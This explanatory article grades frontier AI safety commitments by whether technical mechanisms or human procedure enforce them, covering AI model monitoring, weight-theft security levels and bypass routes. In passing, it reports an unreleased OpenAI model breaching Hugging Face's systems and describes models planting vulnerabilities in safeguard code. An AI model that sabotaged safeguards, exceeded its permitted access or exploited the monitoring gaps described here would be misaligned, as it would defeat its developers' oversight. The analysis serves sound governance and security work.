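# Frontier AI safety commitments: which are enforced by technical controls and which depend on people following procedure

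## What frontier safety frameworks are, and how security work separates rules from mechanisms

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it watches for in its most advanced models and says what it will do when a model has one of them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but laws in California and the European Union now require something similar from the largest developers.

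Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of promises, which differ in what enforces them. If a developer promises to keep users from getting help with a nerve agent, software can check each request and block the harmful ones. If it promises to consult its board before a risky release, no mechanism stops the release when nobody consults the board. Information security has long distinguished between administrative and technical controls. Administrative controls are rules, roles, reviews and training, and they work only if people follow them. Technical controls are software or hardware mechanisms that block, limit or record an action without anyone having to remember the rule. Sorting a framework's promises this way gives some idea of how much of it would still hold if someone forgot to follow procedure.

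Most frameworks cover only a narrow range of risks. The industry's own account, the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, reserves them for harms that are severe, large in scale, credible and possibly irreversible. The model must also contribute something to the harm that existing tools, such as search engines, do not. Ordinary product problems belong in other policies. The Canadian developer Cohere, however, includes discriminatory outputs and insecure code in its framework.

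### What the documents contain

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and finds nine recurring elements. Five of these elements are the most important.

The first is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger. At "High", a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing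 it. At "Critical", the model creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and the safeguards must also cover its development, even if no release is planned. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an "if-then" structure, usually with two thresholds. The first is a level of capability. If a model crosses it, the developer must decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is below the second threshold, the level acceptable for going ahead. Some developers compare that risk with the level at a fixed point in time. Others consider how much their model adds to the risk that already exists, which lets them respond to what competitors do but can also let the acceptable level gradually rise as everyone releases stronger models.

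Eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. All twelve include deployment safeguards, which are meant to keep people from misusing a model that the developer runs for them. At the biological and chemical threshold just described, Anthropic's plan includes "classifier guards" (smaller models that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, red-teaming (hiring people to attack the safeguards) and rewards for outsiders who find a way through. This single entry in Anthropic's table therefore combines technical controls with work that people have to organise.

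Conditions for halting are rarer. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for stopping deployment and eight for stopping development. Both counts include Anthropic, based on a policy it has since rewritten. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

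The last element is accountability, meaning who makes decisions, who is told about them and who can object. METR found some form of it in all twelve. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, which is the company's periodic account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards it runs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, normally receive the report afterwards. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm is to review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

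METR counts whether a framework has text on a subject. It counts a precise requirement the same as a vague hope, and its numbers don't measure whether the company has built anything.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that level a model can, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI reported that it was tightening access to networks and tools, strengthening protection of the weights, and pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 1 September, further tests had led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical, making it the first model to get that label (*Path to Astra*). Staff used test results and expert opinion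 to judge whether the "if" condition was met. Part of the "then" response was engineering, such as isolated test environments. The pause was a decision, and the announcement does not specify whether any mechanism would have stopped a team that kept working.

### From 2023 to the versions now in force

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework on 19 September 2023, piloting an idea that METR had introduced that year. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined afterwards. By METR's count in December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one.

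The texts have changed considerably since, Anthropic's most of all. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In October 2024, the company replaced detailed lists of safeguards for what was then its next safety level with the outcomes those safeguards should achieve. It completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) introduced the new version as a "voluntary framework". The rewrite separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally because, it argues, if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace.

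The rewrite also stopped listing in advance the controls that future models will need. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. There is a fair case for this, since a list written in 2023 could easily require the wrong things in 2026. But it makes compliance harder for outsiders to check, because readers can disagree about whether an argument is strong, whereas anyone with access can check whether a particular control is installed.

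The current version of a framework can be hard to identify. Anthropic's (2026) online version history, in a copy last updated on 26 May 2026, ends at version 3.3, but the policy has reached version 3.4, effective 8 July. Among other changes, version 3.4 narrows guaranteed access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, the latest from April 2026.

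After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) more bluntly described a rewrite already in progress. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for models it released in November, still uses the old categories and the High and Critical levels. The April 2025 text is therefore still the one to read, though OpenAI has already moved beyond parts of it.

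| Developer | Document | Latest version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, revision announced August 2026 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit the new legal requirements. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, while the Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. A reader looking for an OpenAI commitment may therefore have to check both.

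### A rule and a lock

A company that wants to keep visitors out of its server room can tell everyone not to go in, or it can put a lock on the door. The rule costs almost nothing and covers cases nobody thought of, but it doesn't stop someone who hasn't heard it or doesn't care. The lock stops that person too, but people still have to decide who gets a key and notice when a colleague props the door open.

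Security standards have distinguished rules from mechanisms for decades, though they draw the line in slightly different places. The US Security Rule for health data, at 45 CFR 164.304, defines three kinds of safeguard. Administrative safeguards are the actions, policies and procedures for choosing and maintaining security measures and managing the conduct of the workforce. Physical safeguards are the measures, policies and procedures that protect buildings and equipment against intrusion and natural hazards. Technical safeguards are the technology that protects the data and controls access to it, together with the policy and procedures for using that technology. Because all three definitions include procedures, even a technical safeguard is legally more than a piece of software.

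The US standards agency NIST found the same overlap. Its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, used to assign each family of controls to a management, operational or technical class. Management controls dealt with managing risk, people mostly carried out the operational ones, and the computer system mostly carried out the technical ones. NIST acknowledged that many controls fitted more than one class, and it dropped the labels in the catalogue's fourth revision, in 2013. The fifth revision marks whether an organisation, a system or both typically implement each control.

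ISO/IEC 27002, the international counterpart, has sorted its 93 controls into four themes since 2022: organisational, people, physical and technological. This splits the administrative group in two: a policy on classifying data is organisational, while screening a job applicant falls under people. For AI frameworks, that split matters less than what happens when a person fails to do their part, which is a question for all four themes. A locked door is a physical control but works like a technical one in this respect, while a guard who is supposed to check badges is closer to a rule.

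### Why most real controls are mixtures

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of security measures it planned for its more dangerous models. The list is evidence of what the company intended, not of what it runs, but it includes administrative, technical and physical controls. Teaching employees about insider threats is purely administrative, and allowing only approved software to run on company laptops is technical. Sweeping offices for hidden listening devices is physical, although people have to do it. The planned control on access to model weights doesn't fit neatly into one category. An employee who wants access would have to answer a prompt on a hardware security key, write a justification and get another employee's approval. The system can refuse anyone who lacks that approval, but it can't check whether the approver read the justification.

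OpenAI's monitoring of its own models combines rules and mechanisms differently. OpenAI said in August 2026 that automated detectors run at every step as a model generates text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Detection and paging are automatic, but the pause depends on people being awake and willing to interrupt expensive work.

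A technical control can be weak, as a log that nobody reads is. Developers have reason to distinguish controls that block actions from controls that record them, and the appendix on internal monitoring in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate headings for "blocking interventions" and "asynchronous monitoring". The blocking group includes sandboxes, which confine what a program can reach, and reviews of proposed code changes, presumably because a change cannot go in until it passes. The report thus groups controls by what they do, regardless of whether a person or a machine operates them. Grading a commitment requires knowing both what the control does and who or what operates it, so the grading scale has five steps rather than two, from enforced down to mere intention.

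Some safety work can't be handed to a mechanism because nobody can write down in advance what the mechanism should look for, so the scale doesn't rank how seriously companies take safety. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is often work of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A fixed test score that triggered safeguards automatically would be easier to enforce, but it could be wrong. In 2024, Anthropic moved away from tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early.

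The same company's review of its first year under the policy includes one failure of each sort. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. A system that blocked further training without a recorded evaluation could have caught this, and there is little reason to rely on people to remember a deadline. The review also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The same system would have accepted those evaluations because they were on record, so finding the omissions took a person who knew what a good evaluation includes.

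## How to grade a commitment

A reader can grade the commitments in a framework before anything goes wrong, although Anthropic found its own late and incomplete evaluations only after the fact. The method has five steps and ends with two labels, one for what makes the commitment hold and one for how anyone knows that it does. Both scales were made for this reference rather than taken from a security standard, and someone else could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

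### Step 1: Split the sentence

A commitment has up to five parts. The trigger is the event that puts it into effect, such as a model reaching a capability threshold. The action is what the company promises to do or not to do. The condition is what must be true before the company may go ahead. The decision-maker is whoever judges whether the trigger has occurred and the condition holds. Exceptions are the circumstances in which the promise lapses or weakens, and often appear in a different section of the document.

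The parts of a commitment can deserve different grades, and so can several promises made in one sentence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging together as protections for unreleased model weights. An approval requirement can stop someone from accessing the weights, while a log only shows afterwards that someone has accessed them.

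The verb matters too. OpenAI writes in the Preparedness Framework that its safety advisers "will strive" to recommend steps that disrupt its work as little as possible, but nobody could show that they had failed to strive. The framework also says that access to highly capable models "may require additional approvals", which allows for approvals without promising any.

### Step 2: Ask whether a mechanism could enforce it

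Some commitments cannot be enforced by any mechanism, however well engineered. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which ones a large class of mechanisms cannot enforce. These mechanisms watch a system step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. They include firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files.

Such a monitor can use only the steps so far and the next one, and Schneider derived three requirements from this. The monitor must be able to judge each run of the system without comparing it to other possible runs. A breach must also be irreparable: if a partial run τ fails the test, then τ followed by any continuation σ fails too. Otherwise the monitor would have to predict whether later steps would repair the breach. Finally, any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, so that the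 monitor can halt it at that point. Computer scientists call such rules "safety properties", meaning only that some "bad thing" never happens.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first, the program may send messages. Reading a file moves the monitor to the second, where any attempt to send halts the program. "Never release this model without approval" has a similar structure. Release starts blocked, and a recorded approval unblocks it.

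A monitor can't, however, guarantee a promise that something good will happen. Schneider describes a monitor for an online seller that, once a customer has paid, prevents the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service. But the program can simply stop, so delivery isn't guaranteed. The commitment "We will respond promptly to reports of misuse" has the same weakness. A response could still come no matter how long the reports have gone unanswered, so there is never a step at which a monitor could intervene.

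Adding a deadline to a commitment does not necessarily let a monitor enforce it. If a company promises to respond within 30 minutes, a breach happens at a definite time, but a monitor cannot prevent it by stopping time. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. If the rule counts program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it reaches the limit.

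The same rewording works for OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alarm about its own models. No mechanism can make people investigate within 30 minutes, but software could block the next training step once 30 minutes had passed without clearance, because the company controls its training steps. This kind of rewording is worth trying before concluding that a promise is unenforceable. Software that can take actions as well as halt a system can automate a little more. It can page an engineer, for example, so "we will notify" is much easier to automate than "we will investigate".

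Vague standards are a separate obstacle. According to Basin et al.'s (2012) summary of Schneider's result, the sequence of system actions has to be enough to determine whether the system complied, and no sequence of actions shows that a risk is "acceptable". Schneider notes that a mechanism that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, so a company can sometimes substitute a stricter rule that software can apply. However, the stricter rule may also forbid harmless things. For example, refusing every question about biology would prevent a model from helping anyone grow a pathogen, but also from helping students study for a biology exam.

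### Step 3: Test the mechanism

If the company has a mechanism, the next question is whether it would hold up. The classic test comes from a report for the US Air Force, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computer. Anderson's panel assumed that someone with a legitimate account was malicious. It proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

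Anderson first required that the check always run. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards as the check itself. By this reasoning, a release system with an emergency override is no more secure than the override and the people who can use it.

The mechanism must also be tamper-proof. Anderson worried about human programmers, but an AI company must also consider its models, since they may write much of its code. OpenAI lists "Undermining Safeguards" among the abilities it is researching, and one of its examples is a model that plants vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code.

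Lastly, the mechanism must be small enough to analyse and test completely. In the second volume of the study, Anderson equates this with being "capable of being proved to be correct".

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the operating system read and wrote files on each program's behalf, and most of it ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The system also failed to resist tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

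Blocking classifiers can't meet the size requirement if one takes it literally, because they are neural networks and nobody can prove that one will catch every dangerous request. They may still be very useful, but confidence in them has to come from testing. Anderson argued that if a "tiger team" of hired attackers fails to get in, all anyone can say is that the system's security is unknown. That is a harsh standard for a classifier that has survived months of serious attempts, which are surely some evidence that it works. But it is a good reason to ask who attacked the classifier and for how long.

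Anderson's requirements also assume that the system has correctly identified its users, so a monitor that meets them all will still let in someone with a stolen login. They assume, too, that the building is secure and that nobody is tampering with the communication lines.

### Step 4: Ask who can switch it off and what it covers

The person who gets around a company's safeguard may well be an employee with legitimate authority and a launch date to meet. So the grader needs to find out who can disable the safeguard and whether they can do it alone. OpenAI writes that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". One engineer can quietly turn off a safeguard unless software enforces that rule.

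Coverage is the share of the relevant traffic, systems or people that the control applies to. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on its most advanced models, in internal use and in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools, so even if it worked well where it ran, it could not catch problems in the runs it missed. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol.

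Coverage also depends on finding every route to the forbidden action. Schneider points out that, for the rule about files and messages, someone has to identify every way a program can send a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Any coverage figure the company gives belongs next to the grade. If it gives none, the entry should be "unknown", because full coverage can't be assumed without a figure.

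### Step 5: Assign a grade and an evidence level

The grade describes what happens if a person fails to do their part.

| Grade | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | A mechanism blocks the action by default, and no single person can switch it off | A server that won't load a model until two people approve (hypothetical) |
| Enforced with a bypass | A mechanism blocks the action, but one person or one setting can switch it off | The same server, if one administrator can waive the approvals |
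| Detected | A mechanism records or flags the action, and people must then respond | OpenAI's alerts about suspicious activity by its models |
| Procedural | A person must do or not do something definite, and no mechanism blocks or flags a failure | OpenAI's promise to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year |
| Intention | The text names no action definite enough for anyone to say whether it was done | OpenAI's promise to "embrace Zero Trust principles", meaning not to trust a user or device just because it is on the company network |

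When the available information fits two grades, the commitment gets the lower one. For example, OpenAI requires employees to use multi-factor authentication, which blocks anyone who has only a password. OpenAI doesn't specify whether one administrator can exempt an account, so the commitment counts as enforced with a bypass until there is evidence that nobody can do this alone.

The evidence level is a separate label. A control is "promised" if it appears in a framework, "reported" if the company states that it is running, and "checked" if someone outside the company has examined it. A commitment to outside review does not make a control "checked". For example, OpenAI's framework provides for outside auditors to validate its security controls regularly, but each control is at best "reported" until an auditor has validated it.

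A commitment can be strong on one label and weak on the other. One graded "procedural, checked" could easily give better protection today than one graded "enforced, promised", because an outsider has confirmed that people follow the rule, while the company may not have installed the promised technical control yet.

### A worked example: OpenAI's rule for High models

OpenAI's central promise about releases, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), is that a model reaching the High level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

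The trigger depends on people's judgement as well as test scores. Models go through automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then considers the scores along with everything else it knows, which the framework calls "holistic judgment". It can ask for deeper research first, and it also decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

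The thresholds are open to interpretation. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "meaningful" help to novices in creating known threats. In the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic points out that this could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Deployment is the part a mechanism can control, because making a model available happens on computers at a definite moment, and a system can block it. A rule that prevents release until an approval is on file is the kind Schneider describes.

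However, the mechanism would have to cover every kind of deployment. OpenAI's examples of deployments under the framework include public launches, important agents used only inside the company, and changes such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The safeguards the framework requires also depend on the type of risk. A model rated High in biology needs protection against misuse before external deployment. Before large-scale internal use, a model rated High in cybersecurity also needs protection against the model itself pursuing harmful aims. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, the framework's table of thresholds lists only security controls. The framework doesn't mention a gate, and a single one in front of the public product would miss part of the commitment.

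Applying the condition "sufficiently minimize" requires a second judgement. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised "stronger requirements" for what these words mean in practice. That claim has some basis, because staff must write a Safeguards Report that matches each way the harm could happen with the safeguards against it, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. Staff must also choose a measure for each safeguard and the level it must reach.

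But the framework doesn't give those levels, and OpenAI warns that the safeguards in its appendix are examples, not a checklist. The same critic complains that the sections on safeguards leave out the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The critic is right about the omission but overstates the conclusion a little, since the required reports do commit OpenAI to some definite work. An outsider with enough access could establish that a Safeguards Report exists, but could hardly prove that its conclusion broke the promise.

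Under OpenAI's rules, one person can make the final decision. The advisory group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, though the board can reverse the decision. If OpenAI built a technical gate on these rules, that person could open it alone, so the gate would count only as enforced with a bypass.

The exception comes a section later, under "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are real limits, although OpenAI itself makes the assessment. OpenAI also considers other developers' releases when it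 makes its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient, and it doesn't say whether the same limits apply there.

The commitment is procedural, and its evidence level is "promised". Before a launch, people must write particular reports and someone must make a decision. These requirements are specific enough to check, but nothing in the text would physically stop a launch that skipped them. The words "sufficiently minimize" on their own would be an intention. OpenAI made much the same promise in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but repeating a promise doesn't raise its evidence level. Evidence that OpenAI's systems block access to a High model without an approved Safeguards Report would raise the grade, although a bad report with the right signatures would still pass that check.

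### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count an alert as a block. OpenAI suggests, as a possible safeguard against a misbehaving model, logging everything an AI agent does in "an uneditable database" and using software to look for signs of harm afterwards. Such a log satisfies one of Anderson's requirements but doesn't prevent anything, so it should be graded as detected. The mistake is especially tempting where the framework describes monitors that can "stop or catch" malicious human users. Stopping them would count as enforced, with or without a bypass, and catching them would count as detected. The framework includes both, with automatic blocking "when possible" and human review otherwise.

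Another mistake is to treat a reported practice as a promise, because a company can drop a practice without breaking a commitment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company uses isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. That is useful evidence of what OpenAI was doing at the time. OpenAI was open about the possibility of change in September, when it published guidelines for training runs that it called "initial" and said it expected to change.

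Sometimes only the tense of a verb shows that a statement is not a commitment. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that "out of an abundance of caution we have treated models as crossing" a threshold when it could not rule this out. The policy is sensible, and OpenAI later followed it with Astra, but the sentence describes past practice and does not promise to continue it.

People also tend to quote a promise and leave out the exception. OpenAI's commitment to let outsiders stress-test its safeguards applies only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants such testing and if high-quality testing is available. OpenAI could therefore release a High model with no outside test and still comply with the text. The clause about rival developers is easier to miss because it is on a different page from the promise it weakens.

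### Do the grades reward what is easy to automate?

A commitment's grade doesn't measure its importance. A login check can count as enforced, while the decision to release a model that might help someone kill thousands of people matters far more but will probably never be graded higher than procedural. A company that cared about its grades could add rules about logins, or replace expert judgement with a test score that software can read, even though the score might well be a worse safeguard.

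Adding up or averaging the grades makes no sense, because a framework with twenty enforced commitments could still be weak on the most important ones. Comparing how different developers handle the same commitment is more informative.

The objection is weaker against individual grades, because the grader already asks in the second step whether a mechanism could do the job. Procedural is about the best grade available for judging whether safeguards are good enough, so it is not a criticism of the company. But software could hold back a launch until the required reports exist, so a company that relies on people to remember to do this has chosen to.

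Trusting procedure too readily is also a risk. By 1972, most computer security work had gone into procedural controls among people who all held the same clearance. Anderson warned that solving the procedural problems without a technical defence against malicious users "merely provides the illusion of security".

The grades can't show how good a judgement is. One company's release committee might consist of independent experts who regularly send models back for more work, and another's might never have refused anything, but both would be graded procedural. The only remedy is to describe the difference next to the grade, which usually requires someone who has seen the committee at work.

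## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Weight security should suit technical controls better than most other framework commitments, because a computer can be set to block the copying of a file. It matters a great deal, because a developer's other safeguards don't carry over to a stolen copy and nobody can take the copy back. The US research organisation RAND (2024) knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. Its report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the scale that developers and their critics now use to discuss how well a company protects its models.

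### Five levels, five kinds of attacker

RAND's team interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that first appear here |
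|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Outbound data limits built into hardware |
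| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each security level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND calls for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that some will fail. At SL3 it calls for companies to enforce security policies "through code rather than manual compliance", which is nearly the distinction between technical and procedural controls. At SL4 it calls for protection built into hardware at the most critical points, because it no longer trusts software there.

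RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, and the listed measures are only RAND's estimate of the minimum needed to stop them. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that claims SL3 might therefore mean either that it has installed the measures or that it expects to stop the attackers, which is much harder to show.

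One forgotten copy of the weights can also defeat the other protections. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working on the highest security level, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Keeping weights there would fall short of SL2, however secure the data centre was.

### What level 5 would take

In a 2024 report, RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A co-author later argued for that help in an essay for IFP, a US think tank. According to the essay, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and protect them from a state determined to steal them. The essay proposes a government-owned data centre costing tens of billions of dollars, with small pilot sites first. Companies are unlikely to pay for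 this because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft, and a rival that spent less on security would get ahead.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for SL5. It is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard is meant to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of choosing to. The draft therefore starts with the work that takes longest, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

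In this design, the company's research network has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth stops large files from leaving an enclave over the network, so they have to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, or at least require a very different method. One speculative option is to exchange drives once a day.

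Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government powers, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. SL5 has moved from a list of goals to an early design, but nobody has built it.

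### How frameworks use the levels

Google DeepMind relies on RAND's scale the most. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each capability threshold. For models that could significantly help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", a step Google added to RAND's scale. It recommends level 3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

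Earlier versions of the framework recommended plain SL2 for the misuse thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI. IFP's essay had criticised that choice because SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. The "plus" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, simulated attacks and round-the-clock incident response. Most of the examples depend on people, and the clearest technical control among them is a requirement to process untrusted inputs in sandboxes.

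Google says it doesn't call for stronger security for models that could help with biological weapons because the people who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it. This overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief steals the weights and sells or publishes them. Google acknowledges in the same entry that a leak could be "highly damaging".

Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each security level but explicitly not its lists of measures. RAND didn't intend the lists as a compliance standard, so this is a fair reading, but it gives outsiders few specific measures to check. The recommended level isn't strictly required either, because Google can also accept the risk if it judges its security "adequate" on other grounds, such as matching what other companies apply to similar models. Google is therefore stating an intention to meet the level, along with a procedural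 duty to make a judgement.

Anthropic used RAND's report more loosely. Version 2.2 of its policy listed the report among the guidance Anthropic would follow "where appropriate", and Anthropic wrote its own list of attackers. The security chapter of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not mention a RAND security level, and insiders are the only type of attacker it singles out.

### Approval by two people

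Most public detail about individual mechanisms comes from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for its stronger tier of safeguards. The report outlines more than 100 new security controls and describes a few in some detail.

By May 2025, Anthropic had reported that the approval system it planned in October 2024 was running. Under this system, an employee who needs the weights must get a second person to approve each request, so one stolen account or one dishonest employee should no longer be enough to steal the weights.

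Two dishonest employees could still steal the weights together, and one might manage it if a colleague approves every request. Whoever administers the approval system may also be able to get around it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether an administrator can grant access alone, and it conceded in the same report that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The control's grade is "enforced with a bypass", and its evidence level is "reported".

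It is harder to establish which accounts and systems the approval requirement covers. Servers that answer customers' questions have to load the weights without waiting for someone to approve each request, so some automated accounts need a different arrangement. Anthropic's main models also run on Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access to deployed models, but the partners have to operate them.

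### Access that expires

Under Anthropic's system, access to the weights also expires automatically. This helps because people rarely ask to have their access removed when they no longer need it. If an engineer needs two one-hour sessions a week, temporary access exposes the weights through that account for two hours instead of 168.

Expiring access protects less against an attacker who has taken over an engineer's laptop, because the attacker can wait for the next session. Some other controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report limit what a thief can do with a copied password or login token from their own device. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, only approved company devices can connect to systems containing weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks.

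Automatic expiry is enforced with a bypass for the accounts it covers, again because Anthropic doesn't say who can extend or exempt an account. Standing access doesn't expire automatically. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had been reducing the number of accounts with standing access, so some accounts still had it well after the 2025 report. Because Anthropic gave no number, it is unknown how many accounts automatic expiry covers.

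### Limits on outbound data

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which is unusually large for a secret, so a company can make them slow to steal by limiting how fast data can leave. The time needed is the size of the file in bits (8 trillion per terabyte) divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
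| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At the fastest of these speeds, a thief could start in the evening and finish before anyone had looked at an alert. At the slowest, the security team would have three months to notice. A machine enforces the speed limit, but the limit only gives people time to discover the theft, so the control counts as detected.

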